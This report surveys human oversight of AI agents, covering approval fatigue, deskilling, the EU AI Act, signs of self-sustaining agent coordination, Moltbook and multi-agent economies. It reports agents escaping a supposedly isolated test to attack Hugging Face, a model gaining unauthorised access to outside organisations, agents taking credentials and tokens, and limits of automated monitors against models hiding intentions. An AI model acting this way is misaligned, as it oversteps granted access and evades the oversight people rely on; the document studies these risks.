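Many people stop agents from asking for permission. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had approved in advance every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any program it writes in that language. One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second Codex agent without the usual restrictions.

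Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, which warns that repeated approval may only show that the person approving is tired. A tool might still treat that approval as evidence of what its users want.

### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents makes people worse at it, or in their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, the person who wants the task finished also has to look for reasons to stop it. Since most steps are fine, the user stops following them closely and knows less about the situation when something goes wrong. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the user's skills fresh.

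The argument draws on decades of research on automation. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described as an "irony of automation" that the more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets at handling its failures. Later experiments found that people often accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. In recent interviews, experienced developers said they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do.

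Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. AI companies often train models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever output looks confident and is easy to skim, training will lead models to produce more of it, which makes later mistakes harder to notice. This is plausible, but they do not measure whether it happens.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives its user a page to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to handle such requests.

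The best evidence on whether experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use software that marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland. They found adenomas, a type of growth, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before their hospitals introduced the software, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it in the three months after.

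*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published criticism. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, though it should have if the doctors had become less skilled.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period in which they used AI software. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before they used the software and 30.0% after they stopped. However, the software had not measurably helped the experienced doctors while they used it, so they may never have relied on it.

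Some evidence also suggests that AI help keeps beginners from acquiring skills. *Brainrot* (2026) describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those who had an AI assistant were worse at reading and debugging code, especially if they used it passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked an AI for help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The evidence that experts lose their skills is much thinner than the evidence that people stop paying attention.

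### Why organisations leave agents alone

An organisation can let its reviewers' skills fade because maintaining them costs more than it saves. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that pays both for its staff's practice and for the errors they miss. The better its automated checker, the less each hour of practice reduces errors while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice.

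In one example, an organisation with the best checker catches 99.3% of errors while the checker works but only 21.5% when it first fails. With the weakest checker, it catches 86.8% of errors before the failure and 75.0% just after. Training people after a failure comes too late to help at first. If training takes four months to have an effect and people lose 10% of their skill each month, the organisation has to start with 37% more skill than it needs. These results follow from assumed numbers, but the incentive they illustrate is common. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) studies a firm's similar choice of whether to keep workers skilled in case its AI fails.

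Regulators of other dangerous work set minimum levels of recent practice rather than leaving them to the employer. Gan and Gan note that a US nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep an active licence. An airline pilot needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days.

Leaving agents alone also brings immediate gains. Anthropic reports that business users of the automated check produce about 25% more code changes, though keener users may have been the first to adopt it. Managers can see that extra output at once, but the accidents that careful reviewers prevent do not appear in any figures. Competition between firms adds to the pressure to leave agents alone. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that close oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

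The makers of agents also influence this through default settings, which many people never change. From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans used the automated check unless the user had chosen otherwise.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest dropping targets that reward reviewers for volume and making sure reviewers do not benefit from the work they approve. Employers could also test whether their oversight works by planting known errors in agents' output and counting how many the reviewers catch, as airports do by adding images of weapons to X-rays of bags. But this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and employers could use the results to judge staff instead of helping them.

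### The case for fewer approvals

Asking people to approve less might improve supervision, because a reviewer who doesn't have to click through hundreds of routine commands has more attention for noticing when to step in. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, which does not require approving every action. Experienced Claude Code users work this way, approving fewer steps but interrupting more often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, most often because the agent had misunderstood the task.

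Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use when it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the automated check. The two groups of users may have been doing different work, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

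There is less evidence that people use the attention they save to oversee agents in other ways. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with closer review or more safeguards, and found none. Instead, these developers approved more actions without a close look. Anthropic looked at agents that other companies run on Claude through its public service, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes may be harder to find.

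Setting rules in advance does not clearly solve the problem either. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules that people wrote beforehand blocked fewer of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority than did having a person approve each action or letting a model decide. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

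The automated checks also have limits. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that they are better than constant requests, but points out that Anthropic's let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's version cannot protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because such a model could make its requests look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

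The case for fewer human approvals is strong when one agent works for one person, because people are bad at judging the hundredth command of the day and an automated check is much better at it. The case is weaker for groups of agents. These checks test whether one agent's action fits its own user's request, but actions that each pass can still be harmful in combination. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their message board in a software store that they were supposed to use. To notice something like that, a person or another system has to watch the whole group.

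### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. Article 14 requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to spot anomalies, interpret the system's output, and override or stop the system. They must also stay aware that they may trust it too much. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan note that the Act does not specify how these people should keep their competence when AI does the routine work.

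These duties do not yet apply, because in June 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, many agents will fall outside them. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that a system counts as high-risk only if it is part of certain regulated products or is meant for one of eight areas, such as education, employment or law enforcement. An agent that orders gloves for a dental practice would probably not qualify.

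People may also stop an agent too late. Someone has to decide in advance what should trigger an automatic emergency switch, which is hard when agents keep meeting new situations. Undoing the damage requires a safe earlier state to return to. If the company with 1,000 agents halted them all after an hour, they would already have taken 20,000 consequential actions. At Anthropic's rate of 0.8%, about 160 of those would be irreversible. Other companies' agents would carry on, perhaps relying on promises the halted agents had made.

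Responsibility can be hard to assign when agents acting for different people or organizations cause harm together. Suppose a care home's ordering agent and a supplier's sales agent agree to switch to a cheaper brand of gloves. Neither mentions that the new gloves contain latex, and a resident has a severe allergic reaction. For each agent, one company may have made the model, another built the agent and a third used it. All six companies could truthfully say that their own agent had followed its instructions.

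Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem. The Act relies on each company passing information to the next one down the chain, but the care home is not in the supplier's chain and might learn nothing about how the supplier's agent works. The resident could still sue, but would have difficulty proving which company was at fault.

### Whether the Act covers tests

The Act has separate rules for companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the office was using this power for the first time. The office had asked OpenAI for information about the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's summary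 of the report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. Both happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that an exemption for research covers them. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, but not "testing in real world conditions".

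OpenAI can say that nearly all the attacking agents used an unreleased model, in a test that was supposed to be isolated. Critics can answer that the agents reached a real company's servers, and that some of them ran on a model OpenAI has released to the public. If the exemption still covers a test after its agents escape, the Act's rules would be weakest in the setting where the most serious known case of agents coordinating on their own took place.

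Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that the European Commission was still studying OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers. Formal investigations could begin before the end of the month and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

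## How self-sufficient coordination would show in deployed systems

European regulators began questioning OpenAI and Anthropic after agents broke into other organisations' computers. Agents that quietly kept their own work going would give nobody a reason to ask, so someone would have to look for them. Six signs are worth looking for, but each has an innocent explanation too.

### Six signs and their innocent explanations

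Another agent, a timer or a file may trigger an agent's task without a person asking for it. A company that logs these triggers can calculate the share of tasks that people started directly. A low share is normal when one agent directs others. For example, a manager's request for a briefing might lead to 20 tasks started by agents, all of which the manager wants. To distinguish this from self-sufficient coordination, someone has to trace each task back to the last human instruction behind it and ask whether that person still wants the result.

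Agents may also exchange messages that people never read. Access records show whether anyone opened a message, and a reader who knows the work can say whether a sample makes sense. But unread or unclear messages don't necessarily indicate self-sufficient coordination, because machines have always exchanged data that nobody reads, and agents may shorten their messages to save tokens. One check is to translate a sample and use the translation to predict what the agents will do next. If the predictions keep failing, the translation is missing something. In the February 2026 essay *Into the mist*, Clark expects that people will need AI agents as translators and will have to work hard to keep those agents on their side.

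A convention that agents develop themselves appears as a regular pattern that no instruction, program or manual specifies. For example, every agent might start its file names with the same letters. Copies of one model may do this only because they share a habit. One check is to run each copy alone, since a habit would persist. Another is to start a new group with a different pattern already in place. Agents following a convention should adopt the new pattern, while agents with a habit should drift back to the old one.

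Behavior that agents seem to share by custom can come from written instructions, which are easy to overlook. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 17% of early posts mentioned "my human", which looked like a shared custom. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, traced the phrase to the site's instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today".

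In a handover, an agent passes its knowledge or role to another before its own run ends. A researcher can measure how much handover notes affect the successor by starting two copies of it, giving the notes to only one, and comparing their plans. Many handovers simply come from a built-in memory feature. It would be stronger evidence of self-sufficient coordination if agents found another place for their notes after someone switched that feature off, or if a successor adopted its predecessor's goals as well as its facts.

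In *The agents, they just want to talk*, the blogger snats describes trying to reproduce the behaviour of OpenAI's agents at home. Five GPT-5.6 agents had a limited supply of tokens, no task, and the goal of living as long as possible. They soon began leaving each other notes, but the notes were hardly spontaneous, because the agents' instructions had invited them to write "observations, questions, or useful updates" in a shared folder.

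Agents might also buy things for themselves or for each other, such as computing power or access to a model. An auditor could trace payments from every account that agents control and find out who uses what they bought. Renting a bigger server to process an employer's data is ordinary work, but if the agents kept paying for the server after the employer cancelled the task, that would be a sign of self-sufficient coordination.

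Marketplaces where agents sell services to each other are a natural place to look for self-sufficient coordination, because they record payments. But the number of payments is weak evidence by itself, because one person may own both the buyer and the seller and pass money between them to make the market look busy.

Finally, work can continue after it no longer serves a human purpose. A company could find such work by withholding a random sample of results and counting the complaints. This would also turn up plenty of ordinary neglect, such as scheduled reports that nobody reads. Those reports stop when someone cancels the schedule, whereas self-sustaining work would start again because other agents depend on it and would request it or do it themselves.

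### Ten tasks at a museum

Suppose a small museum uses agents for its exhibitions, building, fundraising and shop, and the agents complete ten tasks on June 1. The table lists the most recent staff instruction that led to each task.

| Task | What started it | Last human instruction behind it | Age of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write labels for a new exhibition | A curator's request | The curator's request | Same day |
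| 2. Translate the labels into French | Task 1 | The curator's request | Same day |
| 3. Order card for printing the labels | Task 1 | The curator's request | Same day |
| 4. Check the humidity in the storeroom | A nightly timer | The building manager's request for nightly checks | 16 months |
| 5. Order a new humidity sensor | Task 4 | The building manager's request for nightly checks | 16 months |
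| 6. Send donors a newsletter | A monthly timer | A fundraiser's request for a newsletter | 8 months |
| 7. Forecast next week's visitor numbers | A note from last week's forecasting agent | The director's request for help in choosing summer opening hours | 4 months |
| 8. Put the forecast in a shared folder | Task 7 | The director's request about opening hours | 4 months |
| 9. Reorder postcards for the shop | Task 8 | The director's request about opening hours | 4 months |
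| 10. Compare last week's forecast with ticket sales | Task 7 | The director's request about opening hours | 4 months |

A person directly started only one of the ten tasks, but this count understates human involvement at the museum, because the curator clearly wants the translation and the card too. Three tasks follow from a human instruction given in the past month. Eight do if the limit is a year, so the figure can't be interpreted without the time limit.

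An old instruction can still serve a purpose. The building manager still wants the humidity checks after 16 months. The director chose the summer hours in March and has forgotten about the forecasts, but the shop's agent has begun to use them to decide how many postcards to order. If the director stopped the forecasts, the shop might run out of postcards, and the shop manager would not know why.

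The museum would not see any of this in its ordinary figures, because all ten tasks finished on time, the labels are on the walls and the postcards are in the shop.

The change can also be too gradual to notice. Suppose the museum's agents complete ten tasks a day, and at first every task comes from a recent human instruction. Each month, the agents replace a tenth of the remaining tasks of this kind with tasks they start from older instructions. After n months, the share of tasks with a recent human origin is 0.9ⁿ, which is 53% after six months and 28% after a year, though the museum still gets ten finished tasks a day.

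### Changing or withdrawing the human part

Watching agents gives only clues about whether they can coordinate without people. Intervening is a stronger test. People can change their instructions and see whether the agents follow them, which tests whether people still control the work. They can also stop contributing to find out whether the work stalls or continues without them. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes.

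| | Stalls when people withdraw | Carries on when people withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows a changed instruction** | An ordinary assistant | Good automation, like a thermostat in an empty house |
| **Ignores or reverses the change** | A faulty system that people can end by walking away | Self-sustaining coordination that people no longer control |

At the museum, the director could tell the agents to stop forecasting. If the forecasts end and the shop's agent goes back to counting postcards, the group has followed the instruction. If the shop's agent gets another agent to produce the forecasts, it has reversed the director's decision, even though its only goal is to keep the shop stocked.

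To test whether a group of AI agents still depends on people, testers should withdraw human instructions, approvals, money and access one at a time. Cutting off the money would stop almost any group, whether or not it still needed instructions. The test should last longer than the longest gap between scheduled tasks, because a week without instructions would not affect a monthly newsletter, and long enough for new agents to replace some of the old ones. Since output varies anyway, testers also need a similar group, with nothing withdrawn, for comparison.

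Removing supervision from a live system is risky. A company could test a copy with a spending limit instead, but the copy would lack the outside agents that the live system deals with.

### How many agents took part in Moltbook

Moltbook had an accidental withdrawal test within days of its launch. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened the site on January 28, 2026. It works like Reddit, with posts, comments and votes in thousands of groups, but only AI agents are supposed to post. Most of them run on OpenClaw, free software that activates an agent at intervals to read the site and decide whether to write something. Each agent's owner describes its personality in a text file. Agents soon appeared to have founded a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity, which made headlines around the world.

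Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents in its first days. Li reports that the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human accounts behind them, or one for every 88 agents. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) recorded only 175,886 agents that had posted by mid-April, more than a quarter of them just once.

Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, counted 179,651 posting agents, 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments by July 31. The two teams collected their data differently, but the totals suggest that fewer than 4,000 agents posted for the first time in those three and a half months, compared with an average of more than 2,000 a day before that. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, which they updated in October, reported about 185,000 active agents.

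### How much people were steering them

Li tried to separate human influence from the agents' own activity by looking at when agents posted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while a person will prompt an agent at irregular times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the time between posts by the average. Perfectly regular posting gives 0, and purely random posting gives about 1.

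Li could classify 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times in the first two weeks. About 15% scored below 0.5, which Li treats as autonomous, and 55% scored above 1, which Li treats as human-influenced.

These percentages are weak evidence. A person can schedule posts at regular intervals, and an agent that posts only when it finds relevant material will look irregular. An interruption also raises the score. An agent with 20 intervals of exactly four hours and one gap of 48 hours would score above 1.5, unless the calculation excluded the gap. Li also had no list of agents known to be acting alone to check the method against.

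Other evidence of human involvement is stronger. A security hole let anyone post as any agent. Four accounts posted roughly a third of the comments Li collected, almost all on February 5. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart, which suggests a script. Agents can run scripts too, but Li thinks a person was responsible for this one.

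The most alarming posts give particular reason to suspect human involvement. None of the six viral themes began with an agent that Li classed as autonomous. Propensity Labs' *Humans on Moltbook* estimates that people probably wrote 54 of the 93 posts the group had flagged as power-seeking.

### When the site went down

The security hole forced the site offline for about 44 hours, by Li's count. When it reopened on February 3, no agent's login worked, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand.

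Of 629 agents that had looked autonomous early on, 75% posted nothing in the later part of Li's study, which ended on February 10. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%. Li takes this drop as a sign that people had been behind the hostile posts, though it could also have happened because a joke had grown old.

The order in which agents came back would be useful to know, but Li's paper is inconsistent about it. One passage describes agents with irregular timing leading the return, while another describes the regular ones resuming before people got involved. The outage also removed both the agents' access and their owners' attention. It shows that Moltbook's agents needed people to log them in, but not what they would have done if they could have kept posting.

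### Whether Moltbook's conventions lasted

Some words spread widely on Moltbook. More than 521 agents in over 80 groups used "crustafarian", according to Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*. The researchers tested whether such words also acquired settled meanings over the site's first eight weeks. They trained a language model on each week's posts to place words used in similar contexts close together, and measured how far each word moved from one week to the next.

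On a scale where 0 means no movement, words moved an average of 0.23 a week on Moltbook and 0.12 on Reddit. For example, "moltspay" started near words for payments between agents and ended near unrelated programming tools, although agents kept using it.

Lin and colleagues also checked whether a word's movement in one week was related to its movement in the next, as it should be if a community builds on its past usage. The average correlation was 0.31 on Reddit and 0.17 on Moltbook, and shuffling the order of the weeks could easily have produced Moltbook's figure. The researchers suggest this is because the underlying models do not learn from what happens on the site.

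Another possible cause is that Moltbook is new. To check this, the researchers looked at the first eight weeks of a new Reddit forum, where the correlation was only 0.08. Shuffling was unlikely to produce that figure, which is some evidence that the forum's past mattered. But the correlation was lower than Moltbook's, so the comparison doesn't rule out age as an explanation.

*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reached a more positive conclusion. It followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they responded to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular groups, and enforced them. Both findings could be right, since agents may follow the customs around them without those customs building up over time. Some of the norms may also come from the descriptions that people or agents wrote for each group.

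Di Ciocco and colleagues found that, over six months, discussions drifted further from the topics in the groups' names, while early Reddit stayed comparatively stable. Any norms the agents may have enforced did not keep groups on topic.

An agent's owner may influence its behaviour more than its peers do. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites research finding that behaviour on Moltbook depended mostly on an agent's set-up file, not on how others responded. Agents can edit that file if their owners allow it, and in some documented cases agents' personalities drifted or they became hostile. Editing the file could let agents pass on changes that the models themselves do not learn.

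### What became of Moltbook

Meta announced on March 10 that it was buying Moltbook, according to Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent 'social network'* reports that the company was interested in what it called an "always-on directory" that connects agents. Gautam and colleagues found no change in the volume of posts around that date. This is weak evidence about the agents' independence, because the sale did not change any agent's instructions.

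Moltbook is still running, but the number of posts continued to fall in July, while the number of comments held steady. Most accounts were short-lived. Early Reddit, by contrast, grew in the first six months after users could create groups.

The agents were active but did little together. Li found that when one agent commented on another's posts, the second commented on the first's posts only about 1% of the time. Gautam and colleagues found a rate of 6% in a larger sample. The security company Zenity Labs found no evidence of large-scale autonomous collaboration. Many of the agents would probably have written much the same things if they had been unable to see one another's posts.

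About 19% of the posts that Gautam and colleagues recorded were in two groups devoted to creating crypto tokens. Many of these posts followed a fixed template, and the archive does not show who ended up with the tokens or what anyone used them for, so the posts are not clear evidence that agents were acquiring resources.

### The AI Village and smaller projects

The AI Village is a longer-running experiment in which agents work together in public. According to AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own computer, internet access and a place in a group chat. The project hosted 19 models in its first nine months, with as many as 11 agents running at once. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents also have memory files. The project has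 run every weekday since April 1, 2025, and now runs eight hours a day, according to AI Village.

The agents' coordination would not count as self-sustaining, however long it lasted, because staff give them a new goal every one to four weeks. They pursued 16 goals in nine months. Their memory files carry knowledge from one day to the next, but people designed the files to do so.

The project removed one source of human input by limiting its group chat to agents before the 2026 fundraiser. In 2025, when people could still join the chat, four agents raised $2,000 for charity and organised an event with 23 attendees, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*. Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), one of the agents, reported that the 2026 fundraiser had raised $115 from three supporters by day 371 of the project.

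The final total was also lower than in 2025. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* attributes this partly to the lack of people to prod and help the agents, and partly to the fading novelty of a fundraiser run by AI. The agents kept working and produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they did worse at the part that depended on persuading people. AI Digest cautions that this was not a controlled experiment, since the models and much else had also changed.

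In January 2026, the software company Cursor had long-running agents powered by OpenAI's GPT-5.2 build a web browser. Fortune (2026) reported that swarms of agents like these were not yet ready for business use. The project shows how long agents can keep working on a large task, but people chose the task.

The closest case to a full human withdrawal is a hobby project whose operator stopped responding for two months. By the agent's own account, it asked for help 14 times, then stopped asking and worked without instructions until the operator returned. But somebody must have left its computer and model access running, and the case doesn't show whether the agent would have ignored a changed instruction, because it didn't receive one.

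### Which signs have appeared

The table lists OpenAI's message boards as tests because the agents that built them were in training or evaluation, even when they wrote on public websites.

| Sign | In deployment | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks started by agents | Yes, routinely, mostly as part of work that people requested | Yes, including assignments that no person knew about |
| Messages only agents read | Probably, given the volume on Moltbook, but people can read them | Yes, for days at a time |
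| Conventions nobody wrote | Weakly: words and some group norms spread, but meanings did not settle | Yes, in laboratory games and on OpenAI's boards |
| Handovers | Yes, but through memory that people designed | Yes, including at least one that agents arranged themselves |
| Resources bought by agents for agents | No clear case | No, although agents have taken login credentials and each other's tokens |
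| Work that continues after its purpose has lapsed | One small case, by the agent's own account | No clear case: OpenAI's boards depended on tests that people kept running |

In snats's second experiment, one agent took 1,750 tokens from another. Every agent had instructions to live as long as possible, so this shows what agents may do when given that goal, but not that they would adopt it themselves.

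No known group of AI systems has both kept running without people and reversed people's attempts to change it. Evidence is scarcest for the two signs that would matter most for keeping a group running, which are buying resources and continuing after the purpose people gave it has ended.

Part of the reason may be that few people can look. Moltbook and the AI Village are public, but most companies' agents work on private systems. Newton (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much as it did about its agents. Many companies probably could not trace their agents' tasks, since most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept no logs of what agents did.

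## Rules for the places where agents meet

A company can retrain, restrict or switch off its own agents, but not the other agents they deal with. Several researchers therefore want rules for shared environments as well as for the agents in them. The experiments on pricing and cheating give this idea some support, since the information agents could see strongly affected their behavior.

### Whether well-behaved agents lose out

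In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) imagine 100 fishing boats leaving harbour. After a radio warning about whales, 90 boats turn back. The other 10 come home with a catch, so fewer boats may turn back next time. Bariach and Law fear that AI agents will soon work in places with no one in charge, no fines and no reputations. They call this a digital state of nature, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common authority would live in constant strife.

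Their term "unruly swarms" means populations of agents whose collective behaviour nobody can predict from the alignment of each individual agent. Well-aligned agents can still behave badly as a group, and any open environment will also contain some agents that are poorly aligned or deliberately left unaligned.

The more boats heed the warning, the more the others earn by ignoring it. Suppose the fishing ground yields $100,000 of fish a day however many boats go out. If all 100 go, each earns $1,000, but if only ten go, each earns $10,000. A harbourmaster who catches one offender in four would need a fine of more than $40,000 to make those ten lose money on average.

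But an agent has no crew to pay, so losing business does not by itself make it behave worse. Its principal has to notice the loss and then change its instructions or replace it, and people may not notice. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a trial in December 2025 in which Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one, yet people with the weaker model rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger model did. People may likewise feel little pressure to replace a scrupulous agent until somebody publishes a comparison.

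Calling this a "state of nature" also exaggerates the lawlessness, because most agents act for principals. Baronchelli points out that Hobbes thought people were bound by whatever their authorised representatives agreed to. This principle doesn't cover what nobody agreed to, such as the going prices and standard terms that emerge from thousands of separate deals.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language models would choose to live under enforcement. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and decided how much to put into its group's pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's N members, so an agent that contributed c had

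20 − c + 1.6 × (total contributions)/N

If all seven agents join one group and contribute everything, each has 32 tokens. If one contributes nothing, it has 47.4 and the others have 27.4. In one of the two groups, members could then pay one token to take three from another member, or to give another member one. If all six contributors pay to punish the free rider, it drops to 29.4, less than the 32 it would have had by contributing. Each of the six would still prefer to let the others pay.

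Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o chose the group with punishments and rewards at least 97% of the time. In the human study that the game copies, 93% of players were choosing it by the end. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length, chose it only 28% of the time and contributed about five of its 20 tokens, compared with 19 for Llama. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, chose the group every time at its medium setting, which counts against the researchers' suspicion that reasoning makes models selfish.

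These models are about two years old. Each group contained copies of just one model, so the game does not show how cooperative agents fare among selfish ones. The cooperative models hardly ever punished anyone, and GPT-4o never did, while people punished more often than they rewarded. Agents that cooperate well with copies of themselves may therefore be poor at enforcing rules against others.

Agents can also lose to competitors because of restraint that people would not want to protect. The sellers that undercut Gemini in Lee's markets made more money, and their customers paid less. A rule that helped all agents showing restraint would have helped keep those prices high. Bariach and Law's argument is strongest where restraint prevents harm to outsiders, such as the whales, and principals can see what they lose by it.

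### How open an agent economy should be

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) classify the markets in which agents trade by whether people designed them or they grew by accident, and by how permeable they are. The more permeable a market is, the more it and the human economy affect each other.

| | Little passes in or out | A great deal passes in and out |
|---|---|---|
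| **Designed** | A simulated town for research | A city's delivery vehicles, whose agents trade time slots under the city's rules |
| **Accidental** | Agents that begin trading tokens no shop accepts | Shopping and booking agents that companies release one by one |

Tomašev and colleagues expect that, unless people act, agents will take part in the human economy at a speed people cannot follow.

One of their examples is a pair of agents that want the same holiday room for different users. One agent gives up the room, and the other pays it in a currency for agents. The first agent can then spend that currency on something its own user cares about more. If agents traded all 1,000 hotel rooms in a seaside town this way, families who do not mind a longer walk to the beach would get something for giving up their rooms, and hotels would refill cancelled rooms in seconds. These benefits would reach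 people only because the market is permeable.

Suppose a faulty forecast predicts a storm, and within a minute agents cancel 600 hotel bookings in a town. The hotels send their cleaners home without pay, although the cleaners have never used an agent. The town could limit cancellations to 50 an hour. If a corrected forecast came an hour later, the limit would have saved 550 bookings. But if the storm were real, the same limit would stop 550 parties from cancelling when they should.

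A separate currency would partly insulate people, because agents could lose their tokens without anyone losing wages. But people will want to exchange the tokens for something useful, and each exchange lets some of a shock in the agents' market reach the wider economy. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless.

They also stress that no single company or person controls permeability. A hotel that limited cancellations on its own would lose guests to the hotel next door. They recommend starting with supervised trials on small problems, such as running a university campus's electricity grid.

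A designed market could also reduce the inequality in the Anthropic trial. Tomašev and colleagues, following the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, suggest giving every user's agent the same budget to bid for shared resources. They concede that equal budgets would not produce equal results, because a more capable agent would still bid more cleverly.

### General ability from many agents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system that can do any task people routinely do. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that AGI might first appear as a "patchwork" of less capable agents. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could ask a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them, though none could do the whole job alone. As agents found more partners with different skills, the network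 could handle a wider range of tasks.

Their main reason is economic. The best model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheap specialist agents and software that sends each task to the right one. The growth of a network of these agents depends on how easily they can find and pay each other. The network might become generally capable without anyone noticing, because no company would have built it or tested it as a whole. People could also be part of it, doing narrow jobs while the agents set the goals.

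Part of this argument is out of date. In 2025, the researchers could point out that most models completed only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models now complete tasks that take about a week, so a single system may become general before any patchwork does. Still, groups can do things their members cannot, even without anyone planning it. Though far from general ability, OpenAI's agents learned part of the command that ran their scorer only by pooling experiments.

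*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of protection: rules for the market, minimum standards for each agent, oversight, and law. The market rules include fees for behaviour that burdens others. An agent that filled a shared database with material 95% identical to what was already there would pay more than one that added something new. Agents could also put down a deposit before risky work, which they would lose if they acted maliciously or negligently.

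The researchers expect the layers to work well together if they tend to fail for different reasons. Four layers that each stop 90% of problems would let through one in 10,000 if they failed independently, but one in ten if they all failed on the same problems. The second outcome is a real possibility when near-copies of a model check its work.

### Agents that tried to arrange a meeting

Scheduling meetings shows how much agents can need shared rules, even when all of them are honest. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave agents the calendars of a fictional professor and up to seven students or teaching assistants, with each agent acting for one person. Every run had a solution, whether students wanted individual meetings or the professor wanted one meeting with all the assistants.

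With one student and one professor, agents running on GPT-5.4 booked the meeting in all ten runs, but exchanged an average of 162 messages. After agreeing on a time, they kept thanking each other and acknowledging the thanks. With more students, the professor's agent gave out slots as requests arrived and turned later students away instead of moving earlier bookings. Some students' agents deleted existing meetings with their advisers to make room.

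Group meetings went worse. By default, the professor's agent held each conversation separately and could not use one assistant's answer when writing to another. It sometimes gave assistants different times for the same meeting.

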